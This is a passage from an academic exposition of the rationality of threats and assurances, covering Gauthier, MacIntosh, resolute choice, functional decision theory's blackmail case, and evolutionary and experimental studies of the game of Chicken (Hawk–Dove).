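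A failed threat does not pass Gauthier's test, because carrying it out leaves the threatener worse off than if she had never made it. The farmer has to keep her promise only after her neighbour has helped, so she knows that the promise worked, whereas A knows that her threat failed by the time she has to decide whether to punish B. Gauthier later thought he had overlooked this in 1984. Even if the odds looked good when A made the threat, she has since learned that making it was a mistake. A rational agent therefore wouldn't carry it out, and if she knows this in advance, she can't sincerely make it.

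The test also releases people from foolish promises. Someone who promises to meet a friend no matter what, forgetting that he has to prepare for an important interview, need not go if missing the meeting would barely inconvenience the friend. But he can't back out of a bargain just because he could have made a better one. If he offers $100 for something that the seller would have sold for $50, he should still pay, provided it is worth that much to him. Otherwise nobody would have reason to rely on his offers.

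### Does the line hold?

An agent who carries out a threat ends up worse off than if she had never made it. Keeping an assurance can also leave her worse off than if she had never given it, but it doesn't have to. The size of the sacrifice doesn't explain this difference, since the farmer gives up 2 by keeping her promise, while A gives up only 1 by punishing B.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that helping the neighbour will leave the farmer with 0 instead of 8. Promising to help whatever happens is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to her, which is more than the 5 she gets alone. But if she is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves her worse off than if she had never made it, so by Gauthier's test she should break it. So the only promise she can sincerely make is to help if she is lucky. In Gauthier's example, that promise is worth 8 to the neighbour, who gets 9 by refusing to cooperate, so he does not help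 her. The test therefore rules out a risky assurance that would have benefited both of them.

Gauthier responded by looking at policies as well as individual commitments. Suppose A has a policy of threatening people and punishing those who don't comply, and nine of her ten targets have complied. She has gained 18, so punishing the tenth leaves her with 17, compared with 0 if she had never adopted the policy. It is then rational for her to punish him. If she would lose 100 by punishing him, her total would be −82, and she should relent. Gauthier concluded that a rational agent could not sincerely make what he called an apocalyptic threat, even if its chance of failing was tiny.

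This allows some threats again, but A's past profits now affect whether punishing B is rational. She keeps the nine payments whether or not she punishes the tenth target. A straightforward maximiser would consider only what the punishment could still achieve.

Parfit's islander raises the same problem. Suppose he would already have died, perhaps by obeying a fatal order, if he had not become a threat-ignorer. A rescue party has now landed, so if he hands over the coconut, he will soon be free. Parfit used this case against an intermediate version of Gauthier's theory, but it is also a problem for the policy test. The islander's disposition has given him extra years of life, so even if he acts on it and dies, he has done better than if he had never had it. It is hard to believe that this makes it rational for him to die rather than hand over the coconut.

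Gauthier could require that a disposition still be useful at the time of acting. The islander could then hand over the coconut. But the farmer's trustworthiness was useful only until her neighbour had helped her, so this requirement would also let her break her promise.

### MacIntosh's argument that the theories collapse

Duncan MacIntosh (2013) argues in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* that the farmer was free to break her promise all along. He claims that both of Gauthier's theories end up recommending the same acts as straightforward maximisation, and calls this the *reversion problem*.

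Before the harvest, the farmer does best by intending to return her neighbour's help. Once he has helped her, that intention brings her no further benefit. If she should have whatever intentions serve her aims best, she should now replace it with an intention to leave for Florida. Her aims have not changed, and they give her no reason to keep the old intention. The neighbour can predict this, so he refuses to help. Similarly, a nuclear defender does best by having a retaliatory disposition before an attack and losing it afterwards. The philosopher Mark Vorobej had already made this objection to Gauthier's theory of deterrence.

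Gauthier replied in a letter to MacIntosh that an agent whose commitments reverted would not deliberate in the most advantageous way, since everyone would know that her commitments were empty. MacIntosh agreed, but thought that this restated the problem. In his view, the most advantageous agent would not reconsider, but Gauthier still had to explain why someone with unchanged aims shouldn't reconsider.

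A defender of Gauthier can answer that the farmer has to judge a way of deliberating by its effects over her whole life, not choose a new one at every moment. This blocks the collapse, but only by assuming that the moment of action has no special authority, which a straightforward maximiser denies. MacIntosh has therefore shown that Gauthier's theory needs this assumption, not that it contradicts itself.

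### McClennen's resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen rejected the special authority of the present more directly. His book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) distinguishes three ways of dealing with a plan that one will later want to abandon. A *myopic* chooser adopts the plan that looks best now and drops it when something else looks better. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts this and considers only plans she will be willing to complete. A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out because she has adopted it, unless something happens that she did not allow for.

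A sophisticated chooser realises that she would not drink the toxin, so she gives up the million. A resolute chooser decides to drink it, gets the money and then drinks. She needs no physical restraint to follow through, and she ends up better off than the sophisticated chooser by the standards they both accept.

McClennen gave up the principle of *separability*, which requires an agent at each point to choose as she would if the rest of the problem were a new one. Nobody would drink the toxin in a new problem that began with the money already in her account. A resolute chooser can still drink it in the original problem, because there she is completing a plan.

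Resolute choice is more attractive in the toxin and harvest cases than after a failed threat. The person drinking the toxin already has the million dollars that her resolve gained her. If A's only target refuses, A's resolve has gained her nothing. A resolute A who had allowed for a refusal when she made her plan would still punish him, and her only reason would be that the plan had looked good before she knew the outcome. This is close to the position Gauthier abandoned in 1994.

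### Functional decision theory and blackmail

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offered a different defence of agents who resist threats. In their view, an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever it appears, including in another person's accurate model of her. Like an updateless agent, she may therefore refuse a demand that a straightforward maximiser would accept.

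Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who can perfectly predict whether a victim will pay. If she predicts a refusal, she does nothing. Otherwise, she starts a process that will ruin them both unless the victim pays her a comparatively small sum, and she sends a letter demanding the money. A victim who receives the letter seems to face a choice between a small loss and a disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend refusing, because if the victim's decision procedure led to a refusal, the blackmailer would have foreseen it and never sent the letter.

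The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected, in his commentary *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), that this gets the victim's options wrong. She has already received the letter, so she can no longer choose not to face blackmail. If one small payment would save her from ruin, she should make it. People who refuse may receive fewer such letters, but that does not help someone who already has one.

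If the prediction is perfect, nobody who would refuse ever receives a letter. Following the theory's advice then never ruins anybody, but the victim has to reason about a situation that could not arise if she followed it. The disagreement is easier to judge when predictors make mistakes. Suppose B refuses all threats and faces predictors who are right 90% of the time. One in ten threatens him by mistake, and he loses 5 instead of paying 2, so his average loss is 0.5. If he always paid, nine in ten would threaten him, and his average loss would be 1.8.

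Refusing therefore gives B the better average result, but paying gives him the better result whenever a threat arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the average results of different decision procedures, whereas Schwarz compares the acts available to a person who has already received the threat. Both calculate correctly, and knowing who does better on average cannot settle the argument, because Lewis and Parfit already accept that being irrational can be advantageous.

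### Giving the agent different preferences

An economist might avoid this argument by saying that A punishes B because she wants to. If revenge is worth v to her, punishing a refusal is worth −1 + v and relenting is still worth 0, so she will punish B whenever v is above 1. If B knows this, he pays, and backward induction gives the right answer without any new theory of rationality. But if v is above 3, A would rather B refused, because punishing him would be worth more to her than the 2 units he could pay.

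This approach keeps A's choices consistent. Expected-utility theory doesn't require people to want money or safety. If a person's preferences are consistent in certain ways, such as never preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, then we can represent her as maximising the expected value of a utility function. An agent with a taste for revenge can meet these conditions as easily as anyone else.

To represent A as maximising expected utility, we have to let her utility depend on more than what each player ends up with. Suppose a stranger lets her choose between leaving things as they are and an outcome in which she loses 1 and B loses 5, and she leaves things as they are. After B refuses her demand, she faces the same two results but chooses the one in which both lose. No ranking of the results alone fits both choices. A consistent utility function has to treat harming B after he has defied her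 differently from harming him when he has not, so her preferences depend on history.

An agent who resists threats may need preferences about other people's motives. B would rather suffer a punishment worth −5 than pay 2 if giving in to a threat feels more than 3 units worse to him than an ordinary payment. For his refusals to benefit him, though, this distaste must apply only to people who threatened him because they expected him to give in, and not to those who would have threatened him anyway or to warnings like the landlord's.

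MacIntosh proposes that agents really should change their desires in this way. A nuclear defender who wants to minimise harm would come to want to minimise all harm except the harm needed to carry out a deterrent threat. Changing her desires would serve her old aims by making an attack less likely. If she were attacked anyway, she would serve her new aims by retaliating. She would always maximise the expected satisfaction of the desires she had at the time. This also solves the reversion problem, because changing back would make her worse off by the standard of her new desires.

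Her new desire has to be quite precise. MacIntosh thinks she would no longer have a reason to retaliate if she discovered that no threat could have made the attacker less likely to attack. Her preference depends on how the attacker would have behaved in circumstances that never arose.

MacIntosh believes that a fully rational agent would not need a drug or a hypnotist to change her desires. They would change automatically when that was useful, just as her beliefs adjust to evidence and she comes to want the means to her ends. The comparison with means is doubtful, because people normally stop wanting a means once it no longer serves the end. The defender must keep wanting to retaliate after deterrence has failed, when retaliation does nothing for the aim that led her to want it. Lewis allowed that if someone implanted such a desire in herself, retaliating would be rational in the minimal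 sense of satisfying it, but he did not think it would serve her desires as a whole.

### Choosing a policy and choosing an act

We can also represent A as a maximiser without changing her payoffs. At the start of this section, a policy of punishing refusals was worth 1.7 to her and a policy of relenting was worth 0. Both figures use the original payoffs of 2, −1 and 0, with no allowance for the pleasure of revenge. She maximises expected utility when she chooses the policy, but not when she chooses whether to punish.

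For a person facing only nature, it makes no difference whether she chooses a policy in advance or chooses each act when the time comes. Someone planning a walk can decide beforehand to take an umbrella if it is cloudy, or wait and look at the sky. The best plan consists of the best act in each situation, because the weather doesn't depend on what she plans to do. B's choice, however, depends on what he believes A would do if he refused. A's willingness to punish makes him less likely to refuse, and this benefit counts towards the expected utility of the policy but not towards that of punishing him after he has refused.

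The two descriptions of A can lead to different predictions. Suppose B refused without having had a chance to learn what A was like. If A enjoys revenge, she will still punish him. If she follows the best policy for dealing with people who respond to threats, she can relent, because punishing people who could not have known about her policy deters nobody. Seeing her punish only well-informed targets would therefore be some evidence that she was choosing policies.

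The evidence could never be conclusive, because a sufficiently detailed utility function can reproduce any policy. For example, it could give A a taste for revenge only against people who knew what she was like and could have responded. But such a function is little more than a list of what she does in each case under her policy. Any explanation of why she has those particular tastes would have to refer to her original payoffs and how other people respond to her.

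The psychologist Andrew Colman notes a related problem in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction* (2003). Economists often treat whatever a person chooses as revealing what she prefers. If choices always reveal preferences, everyone, including A, maximises utility by definition. The claim that an agent maximises expected utility is informative only if something limits which preferences we may attribute to her.

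### Is expected utility even defined in a game?

Colman also claims, more radically, that maximising expected utility is undefined in interactive decisions without further assumptions. Row can't calculate the expected utility of going straight without a probability that Column will swerve, and in Chicken, Row can't derive one from common knowledge of the payoffs and of both players' rationality.

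*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* holds that games require no new decision theory, which suggests a reply to Colman. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella also needs a probability of rain, and nobody concludes that her expected utility is undefined. Colman is right that Row has to get her belief about Column from somewhere, but once she has one, her expected utility is well defined.

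This reply works for ordinary Chicken, where Row's choice cannot affect what Column does. If Column predicts her choice, she also has to decide whether to hold the probability that he swerves fixed when she compares her options. Suppose x = 1 and Column has already made his best reply to a perfect prediction of Row's choice. Row thinks he probably foresaw that she would swerve, so she puts the chance that he will swerve at 20%. If she holds that probability fixed, swerving has an expected utility of 2.2 and going straight has 1.6, so she swerves.

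If she reasons as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, she treats her decision as also settling what Column foresaw. He has then swerved if she goes straight, which gives her 4, and gone straight if she swerves, which gives her 2, so she goes straight. Her payoffs are the same in both calculations, and in both she chooses the option with the higher expected value.

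## Which kinds of agent do well when Chicken is actually played

An agent that carries out its threats may prosper even if it is irrational. Economists have often assumed instead that competition favours maximisers. In the early 1950s Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that firms that fail to maximise profit go out of business, so the survivors behave as if they maximised it, even if none of them tries to.

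Theorists examine this argument with selection models. Agents of different kinds play each other, and the kinds that earn more become more common, either because they have more descendants or because others copy them. In this literature Chicken is usually called Hawk–Dove, its name in biology. A hawk always goes straight and a dove always swerves.

### Players who recognise their opponents

Suppose that x = 1 and that a population consists only of hawks and doves, who meet at random. Whichever type is rarer earns more and becomes more common, so the population settles at half of each, with an average payoff of 2.5, as in the mixed equilibrium.

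Banerjee and Weibull (1995), in *Evolutionary Selection and Rational Behavior*, studied competition between players who always take the same action and players who make the best reply to their opponent. In one version of their model, the best-repliers know what each opponent will do, as an animal might from watching its neighbours fight. To apply this to Chicken, suppose that some drivers can recognise hawks and doves on sight, and that these recognisers play the mixed equilibrium when they meet each other. The table shows the payoff to the player on the left.

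| | Against a hawk | Against a dove | Against a recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| **Dove** | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| **Recogniser** | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |

The first recogniser to join the population averages 3, while everybody else averages 2.5, so recognisers spread. They do at least as well as doves against every opponent, so the doves die out. The hawks survive because every recogniser gives way to them. If h is the share of hawks among the remaining players, hawks average 4 − 3h and recognisers average 2.5 − 0.5h. These are equal when h is 0.6.

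The population therefore ends up with 60% hawks and 40% recognisers, who all average 2.2. The ability to recognise opponents helped the first player who had it, but once it has spread, everyone scores less than when nobody had it. Collisions rise from 25% of meetings to 40%. These figures are the same as in the game where two drivers decide simultaneously whether to throw out their steering wheels, because a hawk is in effect a driver who has thrown out the wheel. When x = −10, only about 8% end up as hawks, and the average falls from 2.92 to 2.85.

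In another version of Banerjee and Weibull's model, the best-repliers know only how common each action is in the population. In Chicken, once the population has settled, both actions are equally good, so best-repliers do no better than hawks or doves, who always play the same action without reasoning about the game.

In *Evolution of Smart-n Players*, Stahl (1991) found that thoughtless players can survive in other games too. He set "dumb" players, who each repeat a single strategy, against several grades of "smart" players, who reason about what the less smart will do. In games where this reasoning leaves only one sensible strategy, the dumb players who happen to use it earn as much as the smart ones and so survive alongside them. Dekel and Scotchmer, in *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, likewise found that players who make the best reply to the previous period's population need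 not drive out players who inherit a strategy.

Selection among players who recognise each other can still lead to an equilibrium. In the example, a population of 60% hawks and 40% recognisers is an equilibrium of the larger game in which players choose what type to be. Banerjee and Weibull (1993), in *Evolutionary Selection with Discriminating Players*, built a general model of players who treat different types of opponent differently. They concluded that the close link between selection and Nash equilibrium still holds in a slightly more complex form, and that earlier counterexamples were not robust. But selection may preserve an inefficient equilibrium and destabilise an efficient one.

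### Simple and sophisticated reasoners

Real people fall between Stahl's dumb players and perfect reasoners. In *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, Mohlin (2009) asked why selection has not made everyone sophisticated. He used a model that predicts people's first attempts at unfamiliar games better than Nash equilibrium does. Type 0 players choose at random. All other players wrongly believe that everyone else is of a lower type, and they make the best reply to those lower types in the proportions in which they really occur. Type 1 players therefore reply to type 0, and type 2 players to a mixture of types 0 and 1. When researchers fit such models to experiments, they classify most people as type 1 or 2 and very few as type 3 or above.

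In Chicken with x = −10, a type 1 driver assumes that her opponent is tossing a coin, so she swerves. If nearly everyone is type 1, a type 2 driver knows that nearly everyone swerves, so he goes straight and gets 4. Type 2 drivers therefore become more common and begin to crash into each other. The population can settle at 12 type 1 drivers for every type 2 driver, where both types average 2.92. A type 2 driver still expects to get 4 every time, because he doesn't realise that some other drivers reason as he does.

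Mohlin proved that this happens in every game with two options whose only evolutionarily stable strategy is a mixed one, a class that includes Chicken. From any starting point where all the types are present, the population moves towards a state where overall behaviour matches the mixed equilibrium. A population of one type is never stable. The model leaves out the effort of thinking. Including it would favour the simpler types even more.

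Sophistication helps more in games where players gain by staying one step ahead. Mohlin illustrates such games with an experiment by the psychologist Emil Menzel, who let a chimpanzee named Belle see where he hid food. Rock, a dominant male, took the food whenever she uncovered it, so she began to sit on it until he left. He learned to push her aside and search. She then stopped short of the food and waited until he looked away. He sometimes pretended to wander off, then turned round just as she was about to uncover it.

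The Travelers' Dilemma has a similar structure. Two players each name a whole number from 0 to 7. If the numbers match, both get that amount. If they differ, both get the lower number, plus 1.5 for the player who named it and minus 1.5 for the other. Each player does best by naming the number just below the opponent's. Mohlin finds that only the most sophisticated types survive if players cannot see each other's types.

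This changes if higher types can recognise lower ones. A type 1 player names 4, the best reply to a random number. If a type 3 player recognises her type, he names 3, so he gets 4.5 and she gets 1.5. But Mohlin assumes that two type 3 players recognise each other as equals and play the Nash equilibrium, in which both name 0 and get nothing. Type 1 players therefore do better against type 3 players than type 3 players do against each other, and with these numbers types 1, 2 and 3 all survive. Mohlin says the lower types have a commitment advantage, because a sophisticated opponent has to adapt to them.

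In Chicken, even a type 0 player can have this advantage. Suppose that x = −10 and that a driver is known to decide by tossing a coin. A maximiser does best to swerve against even odds, so every maximiser who recognises her swerves. She then averages 3.5, which is more than she would get if both drivers always swerved. If everyone else is a maximiser who recognises coin-tossers and otherwise plays the mixed equilibrium, coin-tossers will spread until they make up about 17% of the population. Above that share, they do worse than the maximisers because they meet each other too often, and their average payoff in those meetings is −0.25.

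### Preferences that pay

Hawks and coin-tossers do not maximise anything, but selection can also favour agents who maximise something other than their real payoffs. In *What to Maximize if You Must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2003) call the difference between an agent's preferences and her real payoffs a *disposition*. An altruist, for example, acts as if part of her opponent's payoff were her own. Players choose according to these preferences, but selection depends on their real payoffs. Heifetz and colleagues prove that if opponents can observe a player's disposition, then in almost every game of the kind they study, and for almost every kind of disposition, she earns more with some degree of it than with none. Selection therefore does not produce a population of pure payoff maximisers.

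The reason is that a small distortion directly reduces a player's own payoff very little, while its effect on the opponent may be much larger. In a version of one of their examples with specific numbers, two firms sell similar products, and the price a firm gets is 19 minus its own sales minus half its rival's sales. If both maximise profit, each sells 7.6 units and earns 57.76. Selling 0.1 units more would cost a firm 0.01 if its rival didn't react. But the rival's best reply is to sell 0.025 units less, which raises the first firm's price and earns it nearly 0.1.

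Now suppose that a firm's manager is overconfident and acts as if the price were 1 higher than it is.

| | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither manager is overconfident** | 57.76 | 57.76 |
| **Only the first is** | 58.02 | 55.75 |
| **Both are** | 56 | 56 |

Heifetz and colleagues prove that selection in this example leads the whole population to a single level of overconfidence, which is 1 with these numbers. Every firm then earns 56, less than if all the managers had seen the market accurately. An accurate manager would still disappear from such a population, because she would earn less than her overconfident rivals.

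The proof doesn't cover the two equilibria of Chicken in which only one driver swerves. It relies on players being able to adjust their choices slightly, as a firm can adjust its sales, but a driver can only swerve or go straight. If Row's enjoyment of going straight is worth only 0.1 to her, she still swerves when she expects Column to go straight. Like a forfeit for swerving, the enjoyment helps her only if Column knows about it and, when x = 1, it is worth more than 1.

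In the mixed equilibrium, even a small distortion in a driver's preferences affects her average payoff, and timidity raises it. Suppose that x = 1 and that Row is known to dislike going straight by 0.1. For both drivers to keep mixing, Row must be indifferent between swerving and going straight, so Column has to swerve 55% of the time instead of 50%. Her average real payoff rises to 2.6. If she enjoyed going straight by 0.1, he would have to swerve only 45% of the time, and her average would fall to 2.4. Timidity loses this advantage if the drivers use their knowledge of each other's tastes to settle who yields.

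*Dynamically Stable Preferences* (Norman, 2004) models players who each have a bias towards one of two actions and receive a slightly noisy signal of both players' biases. When the noise is small enough, it leaves only one equilibrium for each pair of players. If neither bias is strong enough to decide the outcome alone, they reach the *risk-dominant* equilibrium, which is roughly the safer one to play when each is unsure what the other will do. In Chicken with x = 1, the driver with the stronger bias towards going straight does so in this equilibrium, and the other swerves. A driver whose bias is 0.3 beats one whose bias is 0.2 by 4 to 2.

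Each driver therefore benefits from being slightly more aggressive than the other. Norman writes that Hawk–Dove games resemble an arms race in biases. Once both drivers have biases above 1, each goes straight whatever the other does, and they crash.

### When opponents cannot see preferences

A taste for going straight helps a driver only because other drivers react to it. If they can't see it, it changes only her own behaviour, and in a population where half the drivers swerve, she gets 2.5 on average whether she goes straight or swerves. If so many drivers share her taste that more than half go straight, those who swerve get more. Norman describes a model by William Sandholm in which players have their own biases but can learn only how common each action is. In games like Chicken, overall behaviour in this model settles at the mixed equilibrium.

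Norman also summarises a more general 2004 result by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, who let every possible preference compete instead of a few selected for the example. If players can observe each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes are stable. If they cannot, the stable outcomes are essentially those that ordinary selection among strategies would produce, so distorted preferences make no difference. The first conclusion largely holds when players almost always observe preferences, and the second when they almost never do.

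In Chicken with x = 1, a population is efficient if everybody swerves and gets 3. Newcomers can invade any population that does worse if they behave like everyone else towards the existing players but swerve when they meet each other. They then earn as much as the others in most encounters and more among themselves. But they have to recognise each other, and they can keep swerving together only if they don't always make the best reply in real payoffs, which would be to go straight. Efficiency is therefore necessary for a population to be stable, but this doesn't guarantee that a stable population exists.

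The amount of distortion that evolves depends on how often opponents can see it. In the example of the two firms, the bias that evolves is 1 if managers always observe each other's biases, about 0.5 if they observe them in half of all encounters, about 0.1 if they observe them in one encounter out of ten, and zero only if they never observe them. Heifetz and colleagues also found that distortions survive when players always observe preferences but with some error, as long as the errors are limited in size.

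A player could cheat by looking overconfident while really maximising profit. If players could do this without penalty, rivals would ignore appearances. Heifetz and colleagues therefore assume that pretending reduces a player's payoff, by an amount that grows with the square of the gap between the player's real and apparent bias. They borrow an example from the economist Robert Frank, in which someone who could suppress automatic reactions, such as blushing after a lie, might respond more slowly to real danger.

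In the same example, if the gap costs c times its square, the population ends up with these biases:

| Cost of pretending, c | Real bias | Apparent bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| So high that nobody pretends | 1 | 1 |

When managers can easily fake overconfidence, they look almost exactly as overconfident as they would if they could not, but most of it is pretence. Their rivals take this into account. Managers still have to pretend, because one who looked less overconfident than the others would seem more willing to give way.

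Players may also differ in how well they deceive each other. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) considers Hawk–Dove games in which a player always deceives an opponent of lower cognitive ability. The players prefer to swerve with their own kind and to go straight against anyone else. When players of different abilities meet, the abler one gains g compared with mutual swerving and the other loses l. If g is greater than l, players of different abilities can coexist, and players of equal ability always swerve for each other, although mutual swerving is not an equilibrium of the real payoffs.

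If g is less than l, no stable population of this kind exists. When g is greater than l, pairs of unequal ability earn more in total than equal pairs. Players with a rare ability meet unequal opponents more often, so rare types gain and none dies out. The standard payoffs lie on the boundary, since the player who goes straight gains 1 and the one who swerves loses 1.

### Learners that anticipate each other

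A player can also come to be aggressive through experience. Suppose that x = 1, that Row swerves with probability a and that Column swerves with probability b. Row's expected payoff is then

1 + a + 3b − 2ab.

A naive learner gradually changes its own probability of swerving in whichever direction raises its payoff, and treats the other player's probability as fixed. If Row swerves with probability a and Column with probability b, Row's payoff changes at the rate 1 − 2b as a increases, so she learns to swerve more if Column swerves less than half the time. If both swerve exactly half the time, neither has a reason to change.

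An opponent-aware learner also considers how its behaviour affects what the other player learns. If Row goes straight more often, a naive Column will learn to swerve more often, which benefits her. Suppose a and b are Row's and Column's probabilities of swerving, and she expects his next step to change b by r(1 − 2a), where r measures how fast he learns. When both swerve half the time, raising a changes her expected payoff at the rate −4r, so she starts going straight more often. He responds by swerving more, which gives her more reason to go straight. Eventually he always swerves, as if she had committed to going straight, and she gets 4 without having made any commitment.

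Two learners who both reason like this do badly if they start out identical. With r = 0.1, each reduces its probability of swerving until it reaches 1/6. They then crash in 69% of rounds and average only 1.6, although either could get 2 by always swerving. Each goes straight to teach the other to swerve, wrongly treating it as naive. If they differed slightly, one would eventually learn to swerve.

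Such foresight can help everyone in games where the players want the same result. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulates populations of naive and opponent-aware learners playing games that include the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each prefers a safer target if the other might not join in. With one set of payoffs, the whole population learns to cooperate if more than 86% of its members are opponent-aware. This threshold falls as the payoffs become more favourable to cooperation, until no opponent-aware learners are needed.

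The simulations also included Rock-Paper-Scissors, where neither player can gain by teaching the other to yield. Populations of naive learners split into groups that each favoured one move, and their sizes rose and fell in a cycle. Opponent-aware learners quickly brought everyone to the equilibrium in which each player chooses the three moves at random, even when 70% of the population was naive.

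### People in the laboratory

Selection models make a distinctive prediction about Chicken that researchers can test with people. If all the players belong to one population and anyone can meet anyone, behaviour should settle at the mixed equilibrium. If Rows and Columns are separate populations and each Row always meets a Column, the mixed equilibrium is unstable. Suppose that 51% of the Columns swerve when x = 1. Going straight then gives the Rows a slightly higher payoff, so more of them do it. That makes swerving better for the Columns, which leads even more Rows to go straight. Eventually all the Rows go straight and all the Columns swerve, or the reverse if the initial imbalance went the other way.

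Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2010) tested this prediction in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*. Their subjects played a standard Hawk–Dove game in continuous time, earning payoffs throughout each 120-second period. The same people played in both one-population and two-population versions, with the same payoffs. Behaviour came close to the mixed equilibrium with one population, but with two it moved clearly towards an equilibrium in which one group goes straight, the other yields, and payoffs are very unequal.

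The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment's *Online Appendices* (2023) compare the two arrangements on four measures, including how often people played hawk and how unequally they were paid. Each session counts once, to keep the observations independent. If the arrangement made no difference, gaps as large as those at the end of the periods would arise in less than 1 in 1,000 experiments. A gap as large as the one in how much behaviour changed during a period would arise in about 8 in 1,000.

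Belonging to one of the two groups was enough to get subjects the better payoff without a forfeit or a threat, although the possible payoffs were the same for both groups. Evolutionary theorists argue that any visible difference between players, even one unrelated to the game, can start a convention about who yields. Once the convention exists, it is an equilibrium, so even the side that yields has no reason to break it.

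Overall behaviour in the one-population result matched the mixed equilibrium, but individuals did not keep choosing at random in the same proportions. They switched less often in later periods, and most eventually specialised, more of them as hawks than as doves. This resembles the selection models, where a population can reach the mixed equilibrium even though each member always does the same thing.
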